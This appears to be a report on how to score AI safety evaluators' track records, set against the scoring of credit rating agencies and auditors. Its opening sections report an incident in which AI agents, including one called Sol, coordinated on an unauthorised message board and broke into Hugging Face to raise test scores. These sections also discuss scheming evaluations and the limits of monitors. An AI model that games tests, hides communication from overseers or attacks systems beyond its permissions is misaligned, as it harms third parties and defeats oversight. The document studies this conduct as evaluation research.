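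### What Apollo's verdict would need

Apollo's verdict on Sol is harder to grade because it compares Sol with older models. Sol agents took part in the break-in, but that doesn't show that Sol was substantially riskier than those models, which might have done the same in its place.

METR writes that the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. OpenAI could probably help readers compare those models under similar conditions by publishing how many agents of each model came across the message board and what share of those agents joined the attack. Totals alone would mislead, because a model with more agents in the test had more chances to join.

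Apollo used to make bolder statements. In late 2025 it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was likely not capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming, and that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be. Its 2026 summaries for OpenAI's models mostly compare each one with earlier models. Apollo may have had good reason to change, since it reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex got near-perfect scores on its tests of sabotage ability.

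However, relative claims can miss a gradual increase in risk. If the risk rises by 20% with each release, and nobody considers 20% substantial, it roughly triples over six releases while every report remains correct. An evaluator scored on those reports could still have an excellent record.

Absolute claims about catastrophe have the opposite problem, because catastrophes are so rare that an evaluator could reassure the public about every model and seldom be wrong. Apollo sometimes declines to judge, as in February 2026, when it gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A track record should count these abstentions separately, so that an evaluator neither gains nor loses by admitting it doesn't know.

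### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. This argument is strong for the research model that drove the attack, because the behaviour emerged in training and OpenAI never intended to release the model, so it might never have had a pre-release evaluation. OpenAI later ran its monitors over the records of a training run that contributed to the model and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as the run went on.

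Apollo Research overstates the point a little, because Sol also took part and outsiders did test Sol. A test that gave Sol an impossible task and a message board full of other agents' suggestions might have shown that Sol was willing to join in. But an evaluator would have had to think of such a test, and still wouldn't have known about the unauthorised message board on OpenAI's own server. Apollo was also working towards becoming an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

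If Apollo is mostly right, a track record based on pre-release reports will leave out some of the worst events. An evaluator could report accurately on final versions for years while the serious incidents happened elsewhere in the company. METR's Frontier Risk Report did better on this point because it assessed companies' internal use of AI, whether or not they planned to release the models.

OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" for the incident, namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI could have known some of this in advance. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, 93% were among these 198. OpenAI could have counted its unsolved tasks at any time, though it couldn't have been sure which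 were impossible and which were just hard.

The attack surprised some of the people who study these risks most closely. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, called it "an absolutely wild incident" in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and began with what had surprised her. She also called it a major warning shot. METR had foreseen in May that agents were becoming harder to contain, but it hadn't described anything like hundreds of agents attacking another company to improve their test results. A scorer should credit an evaluator for what it actually predicted, because almost any general warning can seem to fit in hindsight.

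Policymakers now want better forecasts. On 30 September, METR's president told a Senate subcommittee how the government might anticipate future incidents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). If such advice specifies the kinds of incident to expect and the period in which they might happen, someone can later check how good it was.

### METR's check on Anthropic

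Evaluators can also check a developer's judgment before an accident happens. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report included a section on the danger that its models might speed up AI research too much. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

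This is useful because it separates two questions that a single grade would combine. A model can cross an early warning line while the risk of catastrophe is still low, because the line is meant to be reached before the danger is high. If later evidence shows that the models had crossed the line in July, METR's doubts will look justified, but its agreement about catastrophic risk could still be right.

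But METR's doubts are hard to score, because "plausible" could mean that Anthropic probably missed its own alarm or only that it might have.

Outsiders will also find it hard to settle the matter. METR disclosed in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain, so even someone who saw all of it might not be able to say who was right.

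Two weeks earlier, METR had reviewed another part of the same Risk Report with much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

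In one of the two reviews, METR had little access and published everything it wanted to, but couldn't independently check Anthropic's account. In the other, it had much better access and could form its own view, but couldn't show readers most of the best evidence for it. Deeper access probably makes evaluators more accurate, but it can also make their accuracy harder for outsiders to check. METR could address this by stating a probability and storing the redacted evidence for an independent reviewer to examine on a set date.

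### Do tests predict behaviour in use?

Comparing the rate of misbehaviour that tests predict with the rate that appears in use would be much more informative than looking at single incidents. An incident like the one at Hugging Face can discredit a claim but reveals little about how good an evaluator's tests are in general. Comparing rates would provide evidence even in a year without a disaster.

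Apollo reported a discouraging result in a research note, which found that its "scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power" for its tests of in-context scheming. Precursor tests measure simpler abilities that scheming would seem to require. In-context scheming tests give a model a goal and check whether it pursues that goal by deceiving people.

Some early verdicts relied on tests of simpler abilities. In August 2024, Apollo tested GPT-4o on 14 tasks covering scheming abilities, self-awareness and understanding of others' beliefs. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, because it reasoned poorly about itself and others when acting as an agent. That conclusion may well have been right, but if simpler tests predict scheming poorly even in the laboratory, evaluators shouldn't assume that they predict behaviour outside it.

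Apollo deserves credit for publishing a result that reflects badly on its own methods. The problem may have worsened since then. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate in September 2026 that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading, according to Apollo's summary.

OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks with its Astra model, described earlier, comes closer to the comparison that's needed because it predicts a rate that the company can check in its own logs. The Hugging Face investigation suggests another method. After the incident, OpenAI improved its monitors and ran them over millions of old training and testing records. The company could estimate how much its earlier monitors had missed by comparing what the two versions flagged. An evaluator that had vouched for the earlier monitoring could then learn how far off it had been without waiting for another incident.

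However, OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting that kind of behaviour, so they may be less good at spotting something new. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's statement that its product safeguards would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. METR didn't check this statement because confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was outside its scope. A fairer test would use misconduct that the monitors' developers hadn't seen.

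### What developers did with the warnings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* is the largest survey of evaluators' findings, and it examines whether anyone acted on them. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own safety frameworks.

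The researchers then looked for a public response to each of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding. For 154 findings (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

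The study shows that developers rarely acknowledge in public that an outside finding led them to fix something specific. This doesn't mean they ignored 86% of the warnings, because a company might fix a fault quietly or leave the evaluator to report the change. SecureBio, for instance, described OpenAI's biosecurity fix to GPT-6.2 Astra in its own report.

The study also doesn't measure whether the findings were correct. A developer might fail to respond because it's careless, or because it has good reason to think the evaluator was wrong. A fix doesn't prove the evaluator right either, since a company may make an easy change to avoid an argument. The 86% describes developers' public conduct and is not an error rate for evaluators.

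The 154 findings without a documented response could still help someone build a track record. They are a good place to look for warnings that nobody acted on, which are the ones later events can test. A researcher could ask the developers which faults they had fixed without announcing it and exclude those. Other testers could then try to reproduce the remaining faults on the original version of the model, and incident reports might show whether those faults led to harm.

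This would reveal false alarms but not misses, because the 211 findings are all adverse. To find misses, a researcher would have to look for reassuring claims among the other 909 findings. The study compared evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs, transport and finance, and concluded that developers would respond more consistently if there were formal procedures for responding to findings and following them up. Such procedures would also leave a dated record of what each developer did and did not fix.

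## How are credit rating agencies scored, and what did the scores miss?

Credit rating agencies have a dated public record, which AI evaluators lack. Companies and governments borrow money by selling bonds, and agencies such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch grade how likely the borrowers are to repay. Anyone can later compare the grades with the list of borrowers that defaulted, or failed to pay on time. The grades have ranked the risk of ordinary company bonds fairly well, but they failed badly on mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Investors could not have foreseen that failure from the agencies' record on company bonds.

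### What a rating claims

Most agencies use a letter scale from AAA, the safest, down to C, with D for borrowers already in default. Grades of BBB- and above are called "investment grade", and lower ones are called "speculative grade", or junk. S&P's scale has 22 steps, counting pluses and minuses.

A credit rating is mainly a ranking of default risk. An agency that grades one company AA and another BBB expects fewer defaults among AA companies than among BBB companies over the same period, but the grades don't specify how many defaults it expects in either group. US rules, listed in the eCFR's *Disclosure requirements*, also require agencies to give an expected probability of default on a form that accompanies each rating.

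One default doesn't show that a rating was wrong, since some BBB companies will fail even if the agency has judged them all correctly. But agencies rate thousands of borrowers on a single scale, each rating has a public date, and a missed payment is usually easy to recognise. A scorer can therefore judge each grade by how many of its borrowers default. AI evaluators publish far fewer judgments and word each one differently.

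### Following a cohort

The usual method is to take all the borrowers an agency rated on a certain date, called a cohort, and follow them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which registers rating agencies, prescribes the steps in the instructions to the SEC's *Form NRSRO*:

1. The agency picks out every borrower it was rating on the start date, leaving out any already in default. A company counts once, however many bonds it has sold.
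2. It groups these borrowers by their grade on that date.
3. At the end of the period, it works out what share of each group kept its grade, moved to another grade, defaulted or paid off its debt. A last column covers ratings that the agency withdrew for any other reason.

The agency does this for periods of one, three and ten years, all ending at the most recent year-end. The SEC's sample ten-year table, which uses made-up numbers, starts with 3,600 companies rated BBB. Ten years later, 28% have the same grade, 11% have a higher one and 37% a lower one. Another 17% have paid off their debts, 3% have had their ratings withdrawn and 4%, or 144 companies, have defaulted.

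The rules on default are strict and count both late interest payments and write-downs of the amount owed. An agency can't erase a default by later withdrawing the rating or giving the borrower a new one. The column for other withdrawals lets readers see whether an agency has dropped an unusual number of ratings, perhaps because the borrowers were in trouble.

The method's main strength is that nobody chooses the cases after the event. Anyone who works back from an accident such as the Hugging Face break-in will find only the reports that concern it. A cohort follows every rating to its outcome, so successes and failures both count. An AI version would start with all the claims an evaluator had outstanding on a set date, such as 1 January.

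A single cohort can still mislead, because a period that includes a recession will make any agency look worse. Agencies may also publish averages over many start dates, though not in the official tables. Small groups are a harder problem. One table in Egan-Jones' *Exhibit 1 Credit Ratings Performance Statistics* (2025) covers one AAA rating, two AA+ ratings and four AA ratings. Each AA rating accounts for 25 percentage points in its row, so the row provides almost no information about how safe an Egan-Jones AA rating is.

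### The accuracy ratio

The accuracy ratio measures how well an agency ranked its borrowers by risk. The calculation pairs every borrower that defaulted with every borrower that survived, then takes the share of pairs in which the agency had ranked the defaulter as riskier, counting ties as half. The ratio is twice that share minus one. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0, and an exactly backwards one −1.

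Suppose an agency ranks ten companies from riskiest to safest, and the companies ranked 1 and 4 default. Pairing each defaulter with each survivor gives 16 pairs. The agency ranked company 1 riskier than all eight survivors, so it got those eight pairs right. It ranked company 4 riskier than the six survivors in places 5 to 10, but safer than companies 2 and 3, which survived. That makes 14 correct pairs out of 16, or 0.875, and the accuracy ratio is 2 × 0.875 − 1 = 0.75.

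The ratio measures only the order, so an agency can score well while its grades become much less safe. Here is an example with 1,000 companies in each of two grades:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade companies that default | 2 | 10 |
| Speculative-grade companies that default | 38 | 190 |
| Accuracy ratio | 0.46 | 0.50 |

With only two grades, the ratio equals the share of defaulters that had the lower grade minus the share of survivors that had it. In both years, 95% of the defaulters were speculative grade. The share of survivors with that grade fell from 49% to 45% because so many more speculative-grade companies had failed. This raised the agency's ratio, even though investment-grade companies defaulted five times as often as before.

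Apollo Research's comparisons of new AI models with older ones have the same weakness. To catch this kind of drift, a scorer also has to compare the default rate in each grade with the rate the agency expected, so the agency has to state a probability.

### What agencies have to publish

Outsiders can only check an agency's statistics if they can see the individual ratings. In 2009 the SEC required agencies to publish, after a six-month delay, the histories of a random 10% of the ratings paid for by issuers (the borrowers selling the bonds). The rule covered any class in which an agency had issued at least 500 such ratings. A 10% sample is poorly suited to studying rare events such as defaults, because if 40 of an agency's borrowers default, outsiders will see about four of them.

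The current rule covers all ratings in the classes for which an agency is registered, going back to three years before the rule took effect or the agency registered. Agencies must post each upgrade, downgrade, default and withdrawal on their websites, free and in a machine-readable format, and update the files at least monthly. They can delay posting a rating action for up to 12 months if the issuer paid for the rating, and for up to 24 months otherwise. They must keep a withdrawn rating in the files for 15 years, which stops them from deleting ratings that failed.

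Researchers still have to collect the files from each agency's website. XBRL US (2021), which promotes the data format the agencies use, asked the SEC to gather the files in its own central system and shorten the delays. In the European Union, the markets regulator ESMA runs a central public database, the European Rating Platform, where anyone can look up ratings from different agencies for free.

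Publication rules don't guarantee complete records. The SEC (2025) reported that one of the three largest agencies had left a significant number of ratings in one category out of its public histories for several years, and many ratings in another category for several months. The SEC didn't name the agency or the categories, so researchers who used the histories during those periods can't tell whether the gaps affected their results.

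The SEC doesn't score the agencies. US law forbids it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, and its credit ratings office does not assess their quality, leaving that to the people who use them. Those users include regulators, who let insurance companies hold less capital against highly rated investments. The association of US state insurance commissioners accepts an agency's ratings based on SEC registration alone, and has warned that this may amount to "blind reliance". In August 2024 it adopted a process for overriding ratings it considers unreasonable.

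Insurers also increasingly use private ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer or to chosen investors. The SEC thinks agencies face more pressure to be generous with these ratings because outsiders can't scrutinise them. The subject is contentious in Europe too. Scope Ratings (2026), a German agency, responded to a call for evidence from ESMA and attached a *Financial Times* article about a "public brawl" among agencies over their ratings of private credit. AI evaluators' confidential reports to developers raise the same problem, and a public scoreboard that left out these reports might cover only an evaluator's more careful work.

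### Why the mortgage ratings failed

To make a mortgage security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. It usually divides the pool into slices. Losses hit the bottom slice first and reach the top slice only after the slices below it are gone. A top slice can therefore be much safer than the loans in the pool, and agencies rated many top slices AAA.

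The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top grade, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 Moody's gave that grade to about 30 of them every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year. Downgraded securities don't necessarily default, and some holders eventually got all their money back. But investors had bought these securities because they were supposed to be about as safe as anything on the market.

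The safety of a top slice depends heavily on whether the loans default together. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top slice loses money if more than 15 default. If the loans default independently, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 27,000.

Now suppose that house prices normally rise and 3% of loans default, but that in one year in ten prices fall across the country and 23% default. The average default rate is still 5%, but the top slice loses money in nearly every bad year, so its chance of a loss is about 1 in 10. An agency could estimate the average default rate perfectly and still be wrong about the top slice's chance of a loss by a factor of more than 2,000.

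A short history makes this mistake easy to miss. In the example, ten years of records have a 35% chance of containing no bad year, and the top slices would then look flawless. The agencies had little experience with subprime loans, the riskiest kind, and had never seen how they would perform if house prices fell nationwide. According to the Commission, Moody's did not build a model specifically for subprime securities until late 2006, after it had rated nearly 19,000 of them.

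The large number of ratings didn't help, because most of the 45,000 securities depended on the same housing market. Together they were closer to one test than to 45,000 separate ones. Evaluators' reports on a series of AI models that share training methods and monitoring software may also provide fewer independent tests than there are reports.

The agencies' record on company bonds stayed good through the same years. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, studied US corporate bond ratings from January 2006 to May 2012 and found no bond in their sample that defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating. They excluded financial companies, which the crisis hit hardest, so the result makes the agencies look somewhat better than they were. Still, an investor who had checked the record on industrial companies in 2006 would have found good reason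 to trust an AAA rating, even though that record held no information about mortgage slices.

The accuracy ratio might not have revealed the problem either. Within one mortgage pool, the contract makes the slices take losses from the bottom up. An agency that gives higher slices higher grades will therefore rank them correctly, even if every grade is far too high.

In the SEC's current tables, agencies at least report separately on seven kinds of asset-backed security, including home-loan securities, so they can't use good results on companies to hide bad ones elsewhere. AI evaluators' records need to be separated by type of evaluation in the same way. A good record of testing chatbots for dangerous knowledge is weak evidence that an evaluator can judge whether hundreds of agents will cooperate in breaking out of a test, a problem too new to have much history.

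### Stable or timely?

Investors want early warning of trouble, but they also want stable ratings. Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds and have to sell when an agency downgrades one to junk. If the agency reverses the downgrade a few months later, the fund has sold at a low price unnecessarily.

Suppose 100 companies report terrible results and ten of them will default within a year. If an agency downgrades all 100 immediately, it warns investors about all ten, but it may later have to reverse the other 90 downgrades. If it waits six months to see which companies recover, it might need to downgrade only 30, but four of the ten may have defaulted by then.

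Agencies tend to present stable ratings as an achievement. KBRA (2026), for example, reported that more than 99.3% of the securities it had initially rated AAA kept that grade over one year. This is reassuring only if the securities really were that safe, because an agency that never reviewed its ratings would score 100%.

In the early 2000s, rating agencies were too slow to downgrade the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, which, according to the Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business*, kept investment-grade ratings until shortly before they went bankrupt. Cohort tables based on ratings from a year before each bankruptcy would count both as investment-grade defaults, regardless of any last-minute downgrade.

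Scores can still miss late downgrades made just before the start date. If an agency downgrades a company to junk in December and the company defaults in February, the one-year table will show a junk-rated company defaulting, as expected, although investors had only two months' warning. The three-year table will show the older, higher grade. This is a good reason to score ratings over several periods, and to keep an AI evaluator's original verdict on file when it issues a new one.

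How quickly an agency reacts also depends on what information it has. Until 2010, an exemption let US companies share confidential information with rating agencies without telling the public. The Dodd-Frank Act removed it. Oxford Law Blogs' *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017) describes a study of ratings from 2006 to 2014, which found that after the change, downgrades became more likely to follow companies' earnings announcements. This suggests that agencies had begun to wait for public news, though the agencies said the new rule was unlikely to make much difference.

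Better work by the agencies can make ratings both more stable and more timely. Congress tightened the rules on company accounts in 2002, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed. Cheng and Neamtiu, cited by Dimitrov and colleagues, found that the agencies then downgraded companies sooner and rated them more accurately, and that their ratings became less volatile.

### What happened when misses became more costly

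The Dodd-Frank Act also made it easier to punish agencies for bad ratings. Agencies had long argued in court that their ratings were opinions protected as free speech under the Constitution. From July 2010, investors could sue an agency by showing that it had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a security properly. The SEC gained the power to suspend an agency's registration for a class of securities if its ratings of that class were inaccurate.

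These penalties fall mostly on ratings that prove too high. An agency may be sued for giving a good rating to a company that then fails, but hardly anyone sues over a bad rating for a company that survives. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore tested whether agencies responded by working more carefully and becoming more accurate, or by lowering everyone's ratings to protect themselves.

They compared rating announcements before and after the Act became law. They counted a speculative-grade rating as a "false warning" if the bond didn't default within a year. They also measured how far prices fell when an agency downgraded a company, reasoning that investors react less to downgrades that contain little new information.

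| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rating announcements | 18,606 | 8,019 |
| False warnings, as a share of announcements | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | 1.02% | 0.65% |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade, relative to the market | 2.46% | 1.25% |

After adjusting for companies' finances and market conditions, the researchers found that the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high as before the Act. For an average bond, the probability rose by about 14 percentage points. The odds of a speculative-grade rating were 1.19 times as high. False warnings became less common in the raw figures, but the economy was recovering. Companies had less debt and higher profits, so agencies should have been giving out fewer speculative-grade ratings anyway.

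The finding depends on the adjustment, which turns a fall into a rise. The researchers added further measures of the economy and got similar results. But they found that ratings had also become harsher after the 2001 recession, which suggests that some of the change after 2010 might have happened without the Act.

Their best evidence is the pattern across industries. They expected Moody's and S&P to be most protective of their reputations where their rival Fitch had a small market share. In the quarter of cases where Fitch's share was lowest, the odds of a false warning rose 8.21 times, compared with 1.35 times elsewhere. They found no such pattern after 2001. The effect on ratings also grew as the bill came closer to passing, which is hard to explain by the recession alone.

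The term "false warning" is misleading, though. A junk rating doesn't predict that a company will default within a year, and most junk-rated companies don't. If 4% of them default, 96% of perfectly accurate junk ratings will count as false warnings. The researchers call their definition "admittedly stringent" and got similar results when they allowed two years for a default, but most junk-rated companies survive two years as well. The study shows that agencies gave lower grades to companies of similar financial strength, but it can't show how many of those grades were mistakes.

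The study also had little chance of finding a benefit. The Act was meant to prevent misses, but the sample contained no investment-grade defaults within a year, before or after the Act. The agencies' misses had been in mortgage securities, which the researchers didn't study because that market had changed too much since the crisis. The Act may have made agencies more careful in rating those securities, but these results wouldn't show it.

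*Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, a later paper by Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, also measured how market prices respond to rating changes. It found that ratings became more informative to investors after the Act, except for highly complex assets. This contradicts the finding that downgrades became less informative, but not the finding that grades became lower. The exception is discouraging because the agencies had failed on complex assets.

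One provision of the Act made agencies legally liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the official documents for new bonds. Its immediate effect is undisputed. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings, the market for new asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the requirement that documents for those securities include ratings. AI evaluators could respond to harsh penalties in the same way, by declining to publish any conclusion that might later be held against them.

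Excessive caution by rating agencies can also harm the companies they rate. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the Act than similar companies without ratings, which they attribute to the low-rated companies' fear of a further downgrade. If a scoring system for AI evaluators counted only the dangerous models they failed to flag, an evaluator could get a perfect score by calling every model dangerous, which would harm developers of fairly safe models.

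## How do researchers measure audit quality when most failures stay hidden?

Researchers can score rating agencies because a company can't easily hide a missed bond payment. But when an auditor approves accounts that are badly wrong, the company has little reason to announce it, and often nobody else finds out. The usual measures of audit quality therefore count only the failures that surfaced. A well-known estimate is that about two-thirds of corporate fraud goes undetected in normal times.

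### What an audit promises

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor checks them. US auditors say they worked to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or deception big enough to matter to investors. They don't promise to find every error, and even a good auditor will sometimes approve bad accounts. An auditor who approves the accounts also isn't judging whether the company is well run or worth buying. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) explains that auditing standards call for a low risk of a wrong opinion but don't set a number, though 5% is a common rule of thumb.

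*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) contains one of the most cited definitions of audit quality. DeAngelo defined it as the joint probability that an auditor will "discover a breach in the client's accounting system" and report it. She meant the probability as the market assesses it, since investors can't see the auditor at work.

Suppose one auditor discovers 80% of misstatements and reports half of those. Its quality is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Another discovers half and reports 80% of those, which also gives 0.4. Both leave 60 of every 100 misstatements unreported, but the first auditor knew about 40 of those 60 and kept quiet, perhaps for fear of losing the client. More staff and better tools would do little for it, because even if it found everything, it would still report only half. If it reported everything it found, its quality would double to 0.8. The second auditor would gain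 most from finding more. An AI evaluator that finds a fault and leaves it out of its public report resembles the first auditor.

Nobody outside the audit can observe either probability directly. When an auditor finds an error, the managers usually correct it before they publish the accounts, so the public never learns of it. The number of failures also depends on the clients. Suppose a careful auditor has 100 difficult clients, 20 of which draw up misstated accounts, and it gets 80% of those corrected, leaving four misstated. A careless auditor with 100 honest clients might have only five that draw up misstated accounts. If it gets 40% of those corrected, three remain, and it has a better record than the careful auditor.

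Doxey and colleagues discuss an auditor who signs a clean opinion without checking anything and turns out to be right because the accounts happened to be sound. If 5% of companies misstate their accounts, an auditor who always does this will be right 95% of the time.

### Restated accounts

A company that discovers a material error in its past accounts has to withdraw and reissue them, which accountants call a "Big R" restatement. About 3% of US public companies did so each year between 2005 and 2024, according to *Data Points* (2025) from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator. Restatements are good evidence that an auditor missed an error, because the company itself has admitted that the accounts were wrong. Doxey and colleagues found that restatements have become less common, and estimate that the resulting share-price losses equal about 0.025% of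 the market's value a year. They conclude that audit quality is probably at a historic high.

But an error leads to a restatement only if somebody finds it. Just under 30% of these restatements came within a year of the company changing its auditor, although only 11% of companies change auditors in a typical year. On those figures, roughly 8% of companies that change auditors then restate, compared with about 2.4% of other companies. Some of the gap may exist because troubled companies change auditors more often. If the rest of the gap exists because new auditors find errors the old ones missed, a low restatement rate could partly mean that few companies had a new auditor check their accounts.

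The number of restatements can also jump for reasons that have little to do with how well auditors work in general. *Restatements* (2025), an article on Audit Analytics' annual figures, describes a 451% rise in 2021, from about 200 to 1,136, among companies in the SEC's "non-accelerated" class, which are mostly small. Most of the rise came from SPACs, shell companies that raise money to buy another business. When so many companies of one kind restate in the same year, the most likely explanation is an accounting problem they share, so, as with the mortgage ratings, their errors are closer to one repeated failure than to a thousand separate ones.

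### Enforcement cases and lawsuits

The SEC publishes a notice when it takes action over bad accounting or auditing. These cases are usually serious, so few of the accusations are false, but the SEC lacks the resources to pursue every fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) cites figures showing that between 2001 and 2014 the SEC issued about 54 such notices a year, while investors filed about 220 securities class actions (joint lawsuits) a year.

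Lawsuits cover more cases, but lawyers choose which suits to bring partly by how much money they can win. A small company can commit the same fraud as a large one and never be sued. Many suits also concern things outside an audit. After prosecutors charged the auction house Sotheby's with price fixing, for example, shareholders sued it for failing to disclose that much of its revenue depended on the scheme. Sotheby's had not broken any accounting rule, so its auditor had not failed.

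A scorer can avoid that problem by counting only cases against auditors. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) covers 141 SEC notices and 153 class actions that alleged bad audits. The most common allegation, in 200 cases, was that the auditor hadn't gathered enough competent evidence. In 122 cases, the auditor allegedly lacked independence from the client. In DeAngelo's terms, these are roughly a failure of discovery and a threat to reporting, so the cases can show that an audit failed and help explain why. However, nearly all of them settled without a court deciding whether the allegations were true.

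### Warnings that a company may not survive

US auditors also have to consider whether there is "substantial doubt" that a company can stay in business for a reasonable period, which Audit Analytics' *Going Concerns* gives as no more than a year beyond the date of the accounts. An auditor who has such doubt adds a warning called a going-concern opinion. This warning is easier to score than most statements by AI evaluators because it specifies a company, an event and a deadline, though not a probability.

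Auditors miss a lot of failures. The American Bankruptcy Institute estimated that 40–50% of the companies that had filed for bankruptcy since 1988 had received no going-concern warning in their last audit. Twelve of what were then the 20 largest bankruptcies in US history took place in 2001 and 2002, and all 12 companies had unqualified (clean) opinions on their latest accounts.

False alarms are far more numerous. The *2023 Going Concerns Report* counts 1,816 companies that received a warning for fiscal 2022, or 24.3% of the total. Bankruptcies of US public companies run to a few hundred even in a bad year, so most of those 1,816 must have survived. Suppose 200 companies went bankrupt and auditors had warned half of them:

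| | Went bankrupt | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Warned | 100 | 1,716 |
| Not warned | 100 | 5,557 |

On these figures, 94% of the warnings were false alarms. Yet 5.5% of the warned companies failed, compared with 1.8% of the others, so a warned company was about three times as likely to go bankrupt. Whether the auditors did well depends on what "substantial doubt" means. If it means a 5% chance of failure, their warnings were about right, but if it means 50%, the auditors greatly overstated the risk. Some of the survivors may also have avoided bankruptcy because their owners put in more money after the warning.

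Auditors seem to have missed fewer failures after the financial crisis began. *The Global Financial Crisis*, a study of US bankruptcies from 2004 to 2010, reports that they became significantly more likely to warn a company before its bankruptcy, after adjustment for other factors. Regulators and journalists were complaining at the time that auditors gave too little warning.

The number of warnings peaked at 2,853 in fiscal 2008, when 28.3% of companies received one, and fell to a record low of 1,261, or 17.9%, in fiscal 2020. The drop of nearly 1,600 is far larger than the number of companies that go bankrupt in a year, so most of it must have been in warnings to companies that survived. This doesn't prove that auditors became more accurate, because the mix of companies on the market also changed.

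Auditors can warn more often without missing fewer failures. *There's No Place Like Home* found that auditors outside the four largest firms were up to 6% more likely to issue a first warning if they worked in a state where such warnings had been relatively common the year before. The local economy didn't seem to explain the difference. The extra warnings added false alarms without reducing misses, which suggests that these auditors were partly following local habit. AI evaluators could easily pick up habits in the same way, since they belong to a small field and read one another's reports.

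A warning might also help cause the failure it predicts. Once an auditor publishes its doubts, banks may refuse to renew loans, suppliers may demand cash in advance and customers may go elsewhere. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed, largely because auditors warn the weakest companies, which are more likely to fail anyway. But if only 5.5% of warned companies go bankrupt, warnings can't have caused bankruptcy in more than 5.5% of them.

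The auditors' score could still be somewhat too high if some of their warnings contributed to the failures. Suppose 20 of the 100 warned companies that failed in the example would have survived without the warning. The auditors would then have foreseen 80 of 180 failures, or 44%, instead of half. With AI, warnings probably more often make evaluators' scores too low, since developers often fix the faults that evaluators report. Still, a public warning about a weak safeguard could help attackers exploit it.

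### Estimating the hidden failures

All these measures depend on someone exposing the problem, and that person often isn't an auditor. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied every reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger role in exposing fraud than investors, auditors and the SEC. In a 2023 paper, they tried to estimate how much fraud nobody had exposed.

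Researchers used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that had approved Enron's accounts. About a fifth of large US listed companies were Andersen clients in 2001. When the Enron scandal broke late that year, all of them came under suspicion and had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers (investors who bet on falling share prices) also looked.

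Suppose the same share of Andersen's clients and of other companies had misstated their accounts before the scandal. If the extra scrutiny exposed every case among Andersen's former clients, the rate of exposure in that group is the true rate of misstatement. Dividing the rate of exposure among other companies by this true rate gives the share of cases that normally come to light.

Dyck and colleagues followed 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They found 168 restatements for reasons other than clerical error. The published ratio implies that about 51 were at former Andersen clients (14.4% of those clients) and 117 at other companies (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so about a third of such misstatements normally come to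 light.

| Type of failure | Cases in both groups | Estimated share that normally comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed through auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Restatements | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement | 59 | 52% |

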